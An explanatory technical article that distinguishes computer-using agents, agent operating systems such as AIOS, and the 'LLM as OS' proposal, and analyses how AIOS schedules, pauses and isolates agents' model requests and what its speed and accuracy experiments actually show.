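# Operating-system agents built on language models: AIOS, OS-Copilot and the idea of a model-run operating system

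## Three ways of joining a language model to an operating system

Since 2023 researchers have combined language models, which produce text, with operating systems, which run computers, in three ways. Some have built agents that operate a computer for its user, opening files and applications much as the user would. Others have written software that manages many agents at once, as an operating system manages programs. A few have proposed that the model itself should act as the operating system. The proposals have similar names, including "LLM OS" (LLM stands for large language model), "AIOS" and "OS agent", and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how operating systems and agents work.

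### What an operating system does

An operating system (OS) such as Windows, macOS or Linux shares a computer's processor, memory, files and devices among programs and isolates those programs from one another. Its privileged core, the kernel, controls the hardware directly. Other programs have to go through the kernel using system calls, which are fixed requests for services such as reading a file or starting another program.

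Suppose someone has typed a letter in a text editor and clicks "Save". So far the letter exists only in the memory that the kernel has given the editor. The editor cannot write to the disk itself, because the processor blocks device commands from ordinary programs, so it makes a system call to open a named file for writing. The kernel finds the folder, checks whether this user may write there, and returns either a number that stands for the open file or an error code. The editor then passes the text to the kernel with another call, "write". The file system, the part of the OS that records which pieces of the disk belong to which file, finds free space for the text. A driver, software for that particular kind of disk, then turns the request into commands that the disk can carry out. Manufacturers write many of the drivers themselves because, as Ge, Ren and colleagues (2023) note in *LLM as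 OS, Agents as Apps*, there are thousands of devices, too many for any operating-system maker to cover. Since the file system and driver handle these details, the editor's code is the same for a solid-state drive and a spinning disk.

The kernel's scheduler switches the processor among running programs many times a second, so each seems to have its own processor, and a music player can run while the editor waits for the disk. The kernel also stops the music player from reading or damaging the letter. It gives every running program its own page table, a list that translates the program's memory addresses into places in physical memory. Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, a survey of systems that treat models as computer components, that with separate tables one program cannot even address another's memory.

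The kernel carries out a system call exactly as the program made it, or returns an error. It checks the caller's permissions but not the reason for the call. If the editor saves an empty page over last year's letter, and the user has permission to change that file, the kernel will overwrite the letter.

### How an agent works

A language model cannot save anything on its own. It takes in text, and in some cases images, and produces text. How much it can take into account at once is limited by its context window, which is measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). When Packer, Wooders and colleagues (2023) compared models for *MemGPT*, a system that gives chatbots a longer memory, the original GPT-4 had a window of about 8,000 tokens, or some 140 short chat messages, and GPT-4 Turbo had one of 128,000. Context windows have grown since then but are still limited.

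A language model becomes an agent when an ordinary program runs it in a loop. Suppose a user wants the March electricity bill moved to a tax folder. The program puts the request in the model's context window, along with instructions and a list of tools, which are functions the program can run for the model. The model generates a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs. The first call might list the files in the downloads folder. The program checks that the call is well formed, runs it, adds the result to the context window, and runs the model again. The model can then use the file names to generate the next call, to open one of the files or move it. The loop ends when the model produces an answer for the user instead of another call.

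MemGPT follows this pattern closely. Its parser checks the inputs of each function call, and the system returns the result to the model, including any error messages, so that the model can try to correct a failed call. A call can also include a flag that tells the system to run the model again as soon as the function finishes. Without the flag, the system waits for an outside event, such as a user message or a timer.

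A tool call resembles a system call and usually leads to one. To carry out a tool call that lists the downloads folder, the program around the model makes the same system calls as any file browser. But while a text editor's programmers decide in advance what clicking "Save" will do, a model's next tool call depends on everything in its context window, including text from files or web pages, and the same request may produce a different call tomorrow.

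### Three proposals with similar names

A computer-using agent uses an existing operating system without modifying it. Hu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), whose survey *OS Agents* gave this family one of its names, describe such an agent by its environment (a desktop, a phone or the web), what it can observe and what it can do. It may observe screenshots or a text description of the screen, and it may click, type, move between pages or call outside tools.

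OS-Copilot, which researchers in Shanghai, Hong Kong and Princeton released in February 2024, is a framework for building agents of this sort on Linux and macOS. It has no connection with Microsoft's Copilot. Wu, Han and colleagues (2024) wanted an agent that could work across the whole system, whereas earlier ones had kept to a browser or a single application. Their agent can run Python programs and bash commands, use the mouse and keyboard, and call the interfaces that applications offer to other programs. A planner splits the user's request into subtasks. For each subtask, the model proposes an action, such as the command "mkdir new_folder", which creates a folder. The framework runs the action, then calls the model again to examine the state of the system and judge whether the subtask is complete. FRIDAY, the agent that Wu and colleagues built with the framework, can also write its own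 tools. The kernel handles the agent's actions like those of any other program, and creates the folder just as if the user had typed the command.

Unlike OS-Copilot, which serves a person, an agent operating system serves agents. The best-known example, AIOS, came from Rutgers University in March 2024. *LLM Agent Operating System* (Mei, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts with the example of a travel agent that books flights, reserves hotels, makes payments and updates a calendar. The agent needs the model to decide on the next step, and it needs ordinary OS services such as disk access. If a hundred such agents share the model, an ordinary kernel has no way to divide the model's time among them or to set aside one agent's half-finished answer while another takes its turn. AIOS adds a software layer, the AIOS kernel, that schedules the agents' requests to the model and manages their memory, storage,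 tools and access rights.

Mei and colleagues call this layer the "LLM kernel", though it is conventional software that stands between the agents and the model. In their design, it runs alongside the Linux or Windows kernel rather than replacing it. The AIOS kernel cannot access the hardware directly, so when an agent needs the disk, the AIOS kernel makes a system call like any other program.

Ge and colleagues had gone further three months earlier, in December 2023. In their proposal, the model replaces the kernel, and agents serve as the applications, which users write in plain language. The context window serves as memory, storage outside the model as the file system, and tools as devices and program libraries. System calls become prompts in natural language. The proposal describes a future system, but it still places an ordinary operating system and its hardware underneath the model.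 Its defining feature is that the model receives the applications' requests and decides what happens to them, though how much of the kernel's work a model could really take over is a separate question.

Scheduling shows how the two Rutgers designs differ. Ge and colleagues suggest that when more requests arrive than the system can handle, the model itself may set their order. In AIOS, a short piece of code sets the order without the model, using a rule such as first come, first served or giving each agent a slice of time in turn. OS-Copilot does not have to schedule requests, because one agent works for one user and the existing kernel already divides the processor among programs.

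### The early uses of the idea

The most ambitious version of the idea came first. On 28 September 2023 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2023) wrote that language models were beginning to look like "the kernel process of a new Operating System". In his view, the model was already coordinating text, sound and images as well as a code interpreter. He expanded on this in an introductory talk that November. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) summarised the talk as describing a new style of operating system with the model at its centre, connecting tools, a file system and several kinds of input and output.

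MemGPT appeared in October, between the post and the talk. Packer and colleagues also call their system an "LLM OS", but it addresses a narrower problem. An operating system can make a computer seem to have more memory than it has by moving data between memory and disk. MemGPT does something similar for the context window, and the model selects, through tool calls, what to move out to a database and what to bring back. Since it applies only one operating-system technique to one resource, MemGPT is better described as an agent with a good memory than as an operating system.

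Writers on this subject have never used its terms consistently. Karpathy compared the model to a kernel process, and Packer and colleagues compared it to a processor. In December 2023, Ge and colleagues used the name "AIOS" for a model acting as an operating system. In March 2024, a paper that shares three authors with theirs used the same name for a layer of scheduling software. Lin and colleagues, in a June 2026 survey, complain that the literature is inconsistent about whether the model is a processor, an OS kernel or a "reasoning kernel". They themselves describe AIOS as treating the model as the kernel, which fits the December 2023 paper far better than the March 2024 software. Because a system's name is a poor guide to its design, it is safer to look at what the model decides and which software carries out the decision.

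### Three hard cases

Some coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, run in a terminal. When a programmer types a request, the agent reads the project's files, edits them, runs the tests and reads the errors. It works through the commands and files of an existing operating system, so it is a computer-using agent even if it never sees a window or a button. But Lin and colleagues argue that the software around such models increasingly resembles an operating-system kernel. It breaks up tasks, passes out tool calls, coordinates sub-agents (agents that the first one starts for parts of the job) and isolates their work.

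When a coding agent has a dozen sub-agents working on the same project, some software has to decide which of them may run and what each may access. An agent operating system does the same work on a larger scale. The sub-agents all serve one programmer and one task, while AIOS addresses the harder case in which agents from different developers compete for the same model and should not see each other's data. A coding agent without sub-agents has none to manage, so it belongs under only one heading.

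Whether a server running 500 agents is an agent operating system depends on how it manages their use of the model. If each agent is a separate program that sends its requests to a model elsewhere, Linux can run all 500 like any other programs, dividing processor time among them and keeping their memory separate, but it will not share out the model. Suppose the model can handle 50 requests at a time and takes four seconds for each. If all 500 agents send a request at once, the last 50 wait 36 seconds before the model starts on them, and Linux will not move any of these forward, even an urgent question from a customer. Adding software that queues and ranks the requests and keeps the agents' histories separate would make the server an agent operating system. If a model read the 500 requests and chose the order itself, the server would come close to what Ge and colleagues had in mind. An agent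 that spent its time clicking through a spreadsheet would be a computer-using agent, even if it ran under an agent operating system.

Copilot, the assistant that Microsoft ships with Windows, is the most confusing of the three cases because the agent and the operating system come together from the same company. Microsoft's *Making every Windows 11 PC an AI PC* (October 2025) announced that a PC should be able to act on its user's behalf. That December, Microsoft began to offer business testers in the United States a box on the taskbar that connects Copilot with other agents and with search (*Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26220.7522*, 2025). At a launch event in October 2026, the head of Copilot gave the example that it would gather the files a user needs for a tax return from all over the laptop, without sending the work to a data centre (Herrera, *Microsoft shows off new Windows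 software, revamped for agentic AI*, 2026). Microsoft planned to start rolling these features out "in the coming months" (Millward, *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, 2026).

In that example, Copilot is a computer-using agent, no matter how deeply Microsoft builds it into Windows. It finds the tax files, and the Windows kernel opens them. Like the calculator, the model comes with the operating system but is not the operating system itself.

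The version of Windows that Microsoft presented at the same event also has to accommodate agents from other companies. Millward lists Codex among those that can already run inside Microsoft's new "execution containers", which restrict the files and networks that an agent can reach. According to Microsoft's announcement, *Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence*, Windows will also give agents their own identities, so that an administrator can tell an agent's actions from the user's. Mei and colleagues gave the AIOS kernel the jobs of keeping agents apart and controlling their access, so Windows has taken on part of the work of an agent operating system. The assistant on its taskbar is still a computer-using agent, and customers buy Windows and the assistant as one product.

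## AIOS: how its kernel handles requests from many agents

When agents call a language model directly, they don't coordinate with each other. A travel agent that needs a long itinerary can hold up a film-recommendation agent that needs one line. If the model runs on a single graphics card, several long prompts arriving together can exhaust the card's memory, so some requests fail and have to start again. Two agents may need the same tool at the same moment, or store private conversations on the same disk. A developer can write code to handle these problems for one agent, but that code can't control other developers' agents. Mei and colleagues moved the handling of these problems into the AIOS kernel, a layer that all the agents share.

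### The three layers

AIOS has an application layer, a kernel layer and a hardware layer. Agents belong to the application layer, and developers write them with the AIOS software development kit (SDK), a library of functions for using models, memory, storage and tools. *Cerebrum (AIOS SDK)* (Rama, Mei and Zhang, 2025) also describes a public hub where developers can share their agents. The hub had no formal process for vetting them.

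The kernel layer contains an ordinary kernel, such as Linux, and the AIOS kernel. Only the ordinary kernel controls the hardware layer, which consists of the processor, graphics cards, memory, disk and other devices.

The AIOS kernel relies on the ordinary kernel for files and devices, so saving a list of hotels requires two kinds of system call. The agent makes an AIOS system call to the storage manager, which then makes an ordinary system call to Linux or Windows. If the disk is full, the ordinary kernel returns an error, which the AIOS kernel can only report to the agent.

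The SDK and the AIOS kernel communicate over HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages, so an agent can run on one machine and the kernel on another. According to agiresearch's *AIOS*, the guide that accompanies the project's code, this helps people whose phones or other small devices lack the resources to run everything.

### From request to reply

One of Mei and colleagues' sample agents plans trips. In their example, a user in New York wants to visit Paris from 4 to 10 July 2024. The agent's instructions list eleven steps, including finding hotels, airports, flights and restaurants, looking up the destination on Wikipedia, and combining the results into a plan. First, the agent needs the model to turn the user's message into a hotel search.

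The SDK packs the user's message, the agent's instructions and the list of available tools into a query and sends it to the AIOS kernel. The kernel turns the query into one or more system calls. Each call's type determines which part of the kernel handles it. "llm_generate" sends a prompt to a model, "tool_run" runs a tool, "mem_write" adds to the agent's memory, and "sto_read" reads from storage. Calls to memory and storage also include the agent's number, so the kernel does not mix up different agents' records.

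For each system call, the kernel starts a thread, a strand of work that the ordinary operating system can run or pause separately from the rest of the program. The thread waits for the result while the kernel keeps accepting calls from other agents. According to *Syscalls*, a page of AIOS's documentation, the thread also keeps a record of the call that includes its status, its priority, any time limit, and the times it was created, started and ended. A developer can use these times to work out whether a slow agent spent its time waiting in a queue or using the model.

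The call then joins a queue. The scheduler keeps separate queues for calls to models, memory, storage and tools, and each queue has its own worker thread, so a quick memory call does not have to wait behind a long generation. When the travel agent's call reaches the front, the worker marks it as "executing" and passes the prompt to the model. When the model finishes, the worker stores the response, marks the call as "done" and wakes the waiting thread.

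In this case the response is a tool call to search for hotels in Paris. A tool system call then goes through the tool queue in the same way. The tool manager runs the search on TripAdvisor, and the kernel returns the results to the agent, which adds them to its next prompt and sends a new query. The agent still runs in the usual loop of model call, tool call and result, but each request passes through a queue shared with other agents.

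### Models as processor cores

AIOS's documentation compares each model to a processor core and calls the software around it an "LLM core". An agent can choose a commercial model reached over the internet or an open model on a local graphics card, and it makes the same system call in either case because the LLM core handles the differences. If a model has no built-in format for tool calls, for instance, the core writes the tool descriptions into the prompt and extracts the tool calls from the model's text.

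Rama and colleagues say that this common interface allows "seamless switching" between models. Developers don't have to rewrite an agent's code to change models, but models are not interchangeable the way processor cores are. Two cores of the same processor give the same result for the same instructions. If AIOS moved the travel agent to another model halfway through its task, the new model might choose a different hotel or get a tool call wrong that the old one would have got right.

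AIOS also has less control over a commercial model than an ordinary kernel has over a processor. It can delay a request, but once it sends the request to a provider such as OpenAI, the provider decides when the model runs.

### Taking turns

The scheduler decides which waiting call to run next. Under first in, first out, calls run in the order they arrived, and each keeps the model until it finishes. Under round-robin, each call may use the model for a fixed slice of time. If it hasn't finished by then, the scheduler suspends it until its next turn and runs the next call. AIOS's *Scheduler* documentation lists both rules.

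Both apply to single calls, not to an agent's whole task. The travel agent makes a new call for each step, so it has to queue again each time, and other agents can use the model in between. Even under first in, first out, an agent with eleven steps cannot hold the model for all eleven in a row while others wait, though it can hold the model for one very long step.

Suppose that three calls reach an idle model at almost the same moment, and the model can work on only one at a time. The travel agent's call arrives first and takes 8 seconds to generate, followed by a math agent's, which takes 4 seconds, and a film-recommendation agent's, which takes 2. If the model handles them in order of arrival, they finish at 8, 12 and 14 seconds, a mean of 11.3 seconds. The recommendation agent's call waits 12 seconds before its 2 seconds of work begin.

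With round-robin scheduling and 2-second slices, each call gets one turn in the first 6 seconds, which is enough to complete the recommendation. The travel agent then gets another turn, the math agent finishes at 10 seconds, and the travel agent runs alone until it finishes at 14. The mean completion time falls to 10 seconds, although the total processing time is still 14 seconds.

Round-robin has a lower mean here only because the longest call came first. If the calls had arrived in the opposite order, shortest first, they would have finished at 2, 6 and 14 seconds under first in, first out (mean 7.3), and at 2, 8 and 14 seconds under round-robin (mean 8). The scheduler cannot just run the shortest call first, because the length of a generation isn't known in advance. Round-robin limits how long shorter calls wait when a long call arrives before them.

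Switching between calls takes time, which the example has so far ignored, because the kernel has to save the unfinished work of one call, load that of another, or do both. With 2-second slices, the model switches calls five times. Two of the switches happen before the recommendation is complete, and four happen before the math agent's answer is complete. The table adds half a second for each switch and also shows the results for 1-second slices, which are the default according to AIOS's *RRScheduler* documentation.

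| Rule | Travel agent finishes | Math agent finishes | Recommendation agent finishes | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First in, first out | 8 s | 12 s | 14 s | 11.3 s |
| Round-robin, 2 s slices, free switching | 14 s | 10 s | 6 s | 10 s |
| Round-robin, 2 s slices, 0.5 s per switch | 16.5 s | 12 s | 7 s | 11.8 s |
| Round-robin, 1 s slices, 0.5 s per switch | 19 s | 14.5 s | 8.5 s | 14 s |

If each switch takes half a second, round-robin with 2-second slices is slightly slower on average than first in, first out. The two break even when a switch takes about 0.36 seconds. Slices of 1 second double the number of switches to ten, which lowers the break-even point to about 0.17 seconds. The recommendation agent still benefits in every case, but the travel agent waits longer. With the shortest slices, it waits more than twice as long as it would under first in, first out.

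vLLM, one of the programs AIOS can use to run open models, generates text for many requests at once, so a short call does not always have to wait for a long one to finish. The scheduler matters most when there are more requests than the model can handle together.

### Pausing a half-finished answer

Round-robin scheduling only works if the kernel can stop a generation and continue it later, which is the context manager's job. The data it has to save depends on how far the model has got. AIOS's *Context* documentation describes two stages. In the "prefilling" stage, the model processes the prompt and computes a key-value cache, a set of intermediate results for the tokens it has read. In the "decoding" stage, it uses the cache to generate the answer one token at a time.

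If the time slice runs out before the model has produced its first token, the context manager saves the key-value cache so that the model doesn't have to process the prompt again. If the model has already begun its answer, the context manager saves the partial answer, either as text alone or with the state of the model's search for the next words.

Mei and colleagues illustrate this with a request to find out whether it will rain at the destination of flight UA057. The model's complete answer would be "Search weather in Paris", but its time slice ends after "Search weather". A text snapshot contains only those two words. When the agent's turn comes again, the context manager gives the model the original prompt and the two words, and the model continues from there. This method suits commercial models, whose providers return text but don't usually give customers access to the model's internal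 state.

For a model on a local machine, AIOS can save more than the text produced so far. Beam search, a common way of generating text, keeps several possible continuations at each step, along with their probabilities, and extends the most promising ones. A snapshot of the search state preserves these alternatives, so the model can resume with the same options it had when the scheduler interrupted it. In the flight example, Mei and colleagues keep only one path at each step to make the process easier to follow.

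Each method has a drawback, which accounts for the switching overhead in the scheduling example. A text snapshot takes up almost no space, but the model has to read the whole prompt again unless the key-value cache is still stored somewhere. Keeping the cache avoids this but uses a lot of memory. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in Mei and colleagues' tests, the cache takes up about 128 kilobytes per token at the usual 16-bit precision, or about a gigabyte for a prompt of 8,000 tokens. A server that suspends twenty such generations needs about twenty gigabytes for their caches or has to move some of them off the graphics card, which takes time. Switching therefore takes more time or memory as prompts get longer, and an agent's prompts tend to grow as it adds the results of each step.

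In tests that Mei and colleagues ran with randomness turned off, the model produced the same final text whether or not the kernel had interrupted it. The first-in, first-out scheduler does not need snapshots because it never interrupts a call, and AIOS's documentation lists no context management for it.

The context manager also handles prompts that are too long for the model's context window, mainly by summarising them. A summary is much less exact than a snapshot, from which the model can resume as if it had never been interrupted. If a summary of the travel agent's earlier steps leaves out the flight number, the model can no longer answer the question about rain.

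### Memory and storage

In AIOS, "memory" means the history of an agent's interactions, such as earlier messages and the results of tool calls. The memory manager gives each agent its own block in the computer's main memory and keeps the history there while the agent is running or waiting. Other agents cannot read the block unless the access manager permits it.

When a long task fills 80% of the block, the memory manager starts moving items to disk. It chooses them by a rule that Mei and colleagues call LRU-K, from "least recently used". Suppose the travel agent has saved its searches for flights, hotels and restaurants, in that order, and has just looked at the flights again. The hotel search has now gone unused for longest, so it moves to disk first. If the agent needs it later, the memory manager reads it from disk. The agent makes the same call as before and gets the same data, a little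 more slowly.

The name LRU-K comes from database research, where K is how many uses back the rule looks in an item's history. With K set to 2, a database removes the item whose second-to-last use was longest ago, so a single recent use is not enough to protect an item. The code in Mei and colleagues' appendix follows a simpler rule and removes the K least recently used items at once. Rama and colleagues likewise describe K as the number of items the manager considers for removal.

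That code also differs from the 80% rule. It counts all the agents' items together, and when the total exceeds the limit, it moves items to disk from whichever agent has just added one. An agent with a long history could fill the memory, and an agent with a short history would then have its own items moved to disk the next time it saved something. A separate limit for each agent prevents this.

AIOS uses ordinary code to choose what to move out, whereas MemGPT has the model choose. Ordinary code is faster and more predictable, but it bases the choice only on when the agent last used each item. It may remove the user's budget, mentioned once at the start, and keep a list of restaurants that the agent has already rejected.

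The storage manager saves data that should outlast the agent's run, such as a user's preference for aisle seats. It uses files and, if the operator wants, a vector database, which represents the meaning of each text as a list of numbers. With the database, an agent can search for "quiet hotels" and find a note about a guesthouse on a peaceful street. According to AIOS's *Storage* documentation, this design comes from the file system in *From Commands to Prompts* (Shi, Mei and colleagues, 2024). That system also has a parser that turns plain-language requests into file operations, so a user can ask for a file by describing it.

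The storage manager keeps earlier versions of files, so users can restore one if an agent damages the current version. In the AIOS terminal, where users type such requests, rollback works only if Redis, a separate database program, is also running. Rollback restores only files, so a user can recover an itinerary that the travel agent deleted but can't use rollback to recover money the agent paid for the wrong hotel.

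### Tools and permissions

Before running a tool, the tool manager checks the parameters in the model's call. A flight search without a date, for instance, would fail, and the agent could correct the call before sending a request to the airline's website. The check covers only the form of the call, so a flight search for the wrong week passes if the date is in the right format.

The tool manager also keeps a table of the tools in use. It adds a tool's name when it runs the tool and removes the name when the tool finishes. Until then, no other agent can run that tool. This makes sense for an image generator that takes up a whole graphics card, but it is less useful for web searches, which many agents could run at once without conflict. Since the table lists only the names of tools, a hotel search for Paris blocks one for Rome. The code in the appendix does not handle calls to a busy tool,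 so a working system needs more code to retry them or report an error. *LiteCUA* (Mei, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) later extended AIOS to agents that operate a whole computer.

The access manager controls permissions. For each agent, it keeps a "privilege group", a list of the other agents that may use that agent's data. If a budgeting agent requests the travel agent's history, the access manager checks the travel agent's group and refuses the request if the budgeting agent is not in it. According to the March 2024 paper, the access manager also logs access requests and permission changes so that an administrator can later see which agent read what.

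The access manager also requires the user's consent before an agent deletes a file or does something else that it cannot undo. It prompts the user to type "yes" or "no" and stops the action unless the answer is "yes". The amount of protection depends on whether the kernel detects every irreversible action and whether users read the prompt before answering.

### Running agents from other frameworks

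By the time AIOS appeared, developers had built many agents with other frameworks. In AutoGen, several agents with different roles solve a task by exchanging messages. MetaGPT gives its agents standard operating procedures like those a company might write for its staff. Both frameworks normally send requests directly to a model. Mei and colleagues wrote adapters that redirect these requests to the AIOS kernel, so developers don't have to rewrite their agents.

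The adapters use a Python feature that lets one program replace a function in another program's library while it is running. MetaGPT's agents call their model through a function named "aask". The adapter replaces this function with one that takes the same prompt, sends it to the AIOS kernel and returns the reply. The agent's code does not change, but its requests now go through AIOS's queue. MetaGPT also looks for a configuration file with the settings for a model, so the adapter creates a fake one.

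AutoGen needs a longer adapter, which replaces the functions that contact the model and several that generate replies and run tools. Such adapters depend on the names and internal workings of someone else's library, so they can break when its developers reorganise it. AutoGen's developers were reorganising theirs at the time, and Mei and colleagues supported only version 0.2.

AIOS manages only the parts of an agent's work that use functions the adapter replaces. The adapter for Open Interpreter, a program that runs model-written code on the user's computer, redirects only the program's model requests through AIOS. If the model replies with a command to delete a folder, Open Interpreter runs the command itself, and it goes directly to the ordinary kernel. AIOS has scheduled the request that produced the command, but its access manager cannot ask the user about the deletion.

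### How far the comparison with an operating system holds

Scheduling is the part of AIOS that owes most to ordinary operating systems. QNX, an operating system for cars and industrial machines, uses round-robin in much the same way. A thread that has used up its time slice goes to the end of the queue, and the next thread of the same priority takes over, according to QNX's *Round-robin scheduling* documentation. QNX's default slice is 4 milliseconds on most processors, while AIOS's is 1 second. A model that generates 50 tokens a second needs 20 milliseconds for each, so a 4-millisecond slice would end before it had produced one. *Architecting AgentOS* (2026), a later proposal for an agent operating system, describes AIOS as having introduced "a basic kernel for process scheduling", which is a fair description of this part of the system.

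The comparison with an operating system is looser for memory. A processor can directly read any part of a program's memory, which holds everything the program is working on. AIOS's memory holds records of past interactions, which the model cannot read until software copies the relevant part into a prompt. The closest thing an agent has to working memory is its context window, which a separate AIOS module, the context manager, handles. The memory manager handles the records of past interactions rather than dividing the graphics card's memory among the agents' generations, as someone who knows operating systems might expect it to do.

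The two kinds of kernel also differ in how they keep programs apart. An ordinary kernel uses the processor to block a program's access to devices and to other programs' memory. The AIOS kernel stores each agent's history under a different number in a Python program, and it can check only the requests that agents send to it. If a developer has put an OpenAI API key in an agent's code, the agent can call the model directly, without waiting in AIOS's queue. To prevent this, an administrator would have to use the ordinary operating system to block the agent's network access.

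## What the AIOS experiments measured

Mei and colleagues tested whether AIOS serves many agents faster, and whether agents still complete their tasks when their requests pass through it. They ran the speed tests on one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, using two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The models ran locally, so internet delays could not affect the timings. To measure task success, they used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap commercial model from OpenAI. The tests ran up to 250 agents at once, except for one that ran up to 2,000. They also limited the model to one prompt at a time, and the meaning of the speed results depends largely on that limit.

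### Speed on one graphics card

The speed tests compared agents sending requests through AIOS with the same agents sending them straight to the model. Throughput was the number of system calls completed per second, and latency was the average time from submitting a query to receiving the full response. The largest gain in throughput, 2.1 times, came with Reflexion agents running on Llama 3.1 8B. Reflexion is a framework in which an agent reviews its failed attempts before trying again.

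Another test compared AIOS's two scheduling rules. It used Llama 3.1 8B and agents built with ReAct, a framework that alternates written reasoning with actions. The agents worked on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems.

| Set-up | Total time | Mean wait | 90th percentile of waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AIOS | 152.1 s | 9.8 s | 11.0 s |
| AIOS, first in, first out | 74.2 s | 3.0 s | 5.0 s |
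| AIOS, round-robin | 77.3 s | 3.2 s | 4.2 s |

With either round-robin or first in, first out scheduling, AIOS roughly halved the total time and cut the mean wait by about two thirds. Round-robin took 3.1 seconds longer than first in, first out because switching between calls takes time. But 90% of waits were under 4.2 seconds with round-robin, compared with 5.0 seconds with first in, first out, because short calls don't have to wait for long ones to finish. Long calls wait longer under round-robin, but if they make up less than a tenth of the total, their waits are above the 90th percentile and don't change it. Mei and colleagues don't give the longest wait, which would show how much round-robin delayed the long calls.

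Even when switching between calls takes no time, round-robin is a poor rule for calls of equal length. If three calls arrive together and each needs 4 seconds, first come, first served finishes them at 4, 8 and 12 seconds, a mean of 8. Round-robin with 1-second slices finishes them at 10, 11 and 12 seconds, a mean of 11. Each HumanEval problem requires one short function, so many of the calls in this test were probably of similar length. Luo, Shi and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Autellix*, which describes a later scheduler for agents, that round-robin can do worse than first come, first served.

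The waits also suggest the queue was short. If every query had arrived at the start of a 74-second run, the mean wait would have been about 37 seconds. A mean of 3 seconds implies that only about 4% of the queries were waiting or running at a typical moment. The order in which queries are served makes little difference when the queue is short, which may be another reason the two rules gave such similar results.

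To test how AIOS scales, Mei and colleagues raised the number of agents from 250 to 2,000, repeating HumanEval's problems so that every agent had one. Total time and mean wait both grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents, as one would expect when the model takes one prompt at a time. This does show that the kernel's overhead stays small as the queue grows. Mei and colleagues also point out that the gap between running with and without AIOS widened, but a gap measured in seconds would widen even if AIOS were exactly twice as fast at every size.

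### Success at tasks

Mei and colleagues measured task success on HumanEval and three other benchmarks. In the programming part of MINT, an agent has up to five turns to solve a problem with tools and feedback. In GAIA, agents answer everyday questions that require web browsing and other tools, and in SWE-bench Lite they fix bugs in real Python projects. Mei and colleagues report that agents did as well with AIOS as without it, and in some cases slightly better.

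One of the HumanEval scores rose from 48.8% to 50.6%, or from 80 to 83 of the 164 problems. The model ran at a temperature of 1.0, so it picked each token at random according to the probabilities it had computed, and the same agent could solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next. If the agent had an even chance of solving 50 of the problems and always got the same result on the rest, the number solved would vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 3.5, and the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 5. A difference of three problems could easily be chance. The result is still reasonable evidence that AIOS does no great harm to an agent's work, which is the most important thing to show about a layer of scheduling software.

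Mei and colleagues credit the gains on programming tasks to the way AIOS's wrapper around the model structures the prompt, and the gains on GAIA to the tool manager's parameter checks and its table of busy tools. A developer could add the structured prompts and parameter checks to a single agent with an ordinary library, without a kernel, and the agent would benefit even if no other agent used the model. Only the table of busy tools needs a layer that several agents share.

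### Interrupted answers

To test whether AIOS can safely interrupt a generation, Mei and colleagues compared the final text of interrupted and uninterrupted runs using BLEU, which counts the runs of words that two texts share, and BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare their meaning. Both scores were 1.0, the maximum, for Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, with either text or search-state snapshots.

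With randomness turned off, as it was here, a model that resumes from a correct copy of its earlier state should produce the same words as it would have without the interruption. The scores therefore show that the snapshots were good copies. They don't measure how much time or memory a snapshot takes, and they don't cover a model running at a temperature of 1.0. At that temperature two uninterrupted runs would already differ, so a tester would have to compare success rates over many runs.

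### What AIOS was faster than

In the runs without AIOS, the agents loaded their prompts onto the graphics card without coordinating, so some attempts ran out of memory and had to start again. Mei and colleagues attribute AIOS's higher throughput to avoiding these failed attempts, because the scheduler sends a prompt to the card only when there is room for it.

Any queue would avoid it. A programmer could use a lock, a standard feature of programming languages that takes a few lines of code, to make each agent wait for the previous prompt to finish. The fastest total time in the table came from first in, first out scheduling, which is little more than such a lock and never uses the context manager. The figure of 2.1 therefore measures the benefit of a queue over no queue. Unlike a lock in one developer's code, AIOS's queue covers every developer's agents, but programs such as vLLM, which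 run models for many users, already gave server operators shared queues.

### Continuous batching

These programs, called serving engines, normally process many prompts at once. To produce a single token, a graphics card has to read all the model's weights from its memory, about 16 gigabytes for Llama 3.1 8B at 16-bit precision. It can use the same read to compute the next token for many other prompts in little extra time. A card that works on one prompt spends most of its time reading weights and very little computing with them.

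The simplest way to share this work is to run a batch of prompts together until the last answer finishes, but the places freed by shorter answers then stay empty. With continuous batching, the engine can replace a finished answer with a waiting prompt after any token. vLLM combines this with PagedAttention, which, as Lin and colleagues explain, divides the key-value cache into fixed-size blocks and allocates them on demand. Because the engine doesn't have to reserve memory for the longest answer a model might give, more prompts fit on the card.

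The three calls from the earlier scheduling example, which need 8, 4 and 2 seconds, would all start at once. If the card ran three prompts nearly as fast as one, they would finish at about 8, 4 and 2 seconds. Their mean finishing time would be about 4.7 seconds, compared with 11.3 under first in, first out and 10 under round-robin with free switching.

The card in Mei and colleagues' tests had room for far more than three calls at once. Llama's weights took up 16 of its 24 gigabytes, and setting aside 2 for working space leaves 6. At about 128 kilobytes per token, that is enough to cache more than 45,000 tokens, or 45 calls of 1,000 tokens each. Even if batching halved the speed of every call, the card would complete over twenty times as many calls in the same time as it would running them one by one.

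AIOS's measured gain would probably shrink to very little in a comparison with an engine like vLLM. When a new prompt does not fit, vLLM keeps it in a queue, so agents that sent their requests straight to vLLM would not lose time on failed attempts. By default, vLLM handles the queue first come, first served, the same order that did best in AIOS. If AIOS were placed in front of vLLM and still sent one prompt at a time, it would slow the engine down. If it sent many prompts together, its scheduler could help only when there were more calls than the card could hold, and only by choosing a better order than vLLM's.

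### Schedulers that keep track of the whole task

Researchers have since looked for that better order. Luo and colleagues built Autellix on top of vLLM and compared the two. They cite AIOS but did not test it. They point out that an engine receives only separate calls, while a user waits for the whole task, which they call a program. When the engine is busy, a program spends most of its time waiting, and a short program can get stuck behind the many calls of a long one.

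Autellix keeps a table of running programs, modelled on the one in an ordinary operating system, and records how much time each program's finished calls have spent on the model. New calls from the programs with the lowest totals go first. This ordering assumes that a program that has already used a lot of time is unlikely to finish soon, since its full running time can't be known in advance. To limit switching, Autellix sorts calls into a few priority levels and serves the calls within each level in order of arrival. It moves a call to the top level if the call's program has waited too long in proportion to the time it has spent running.

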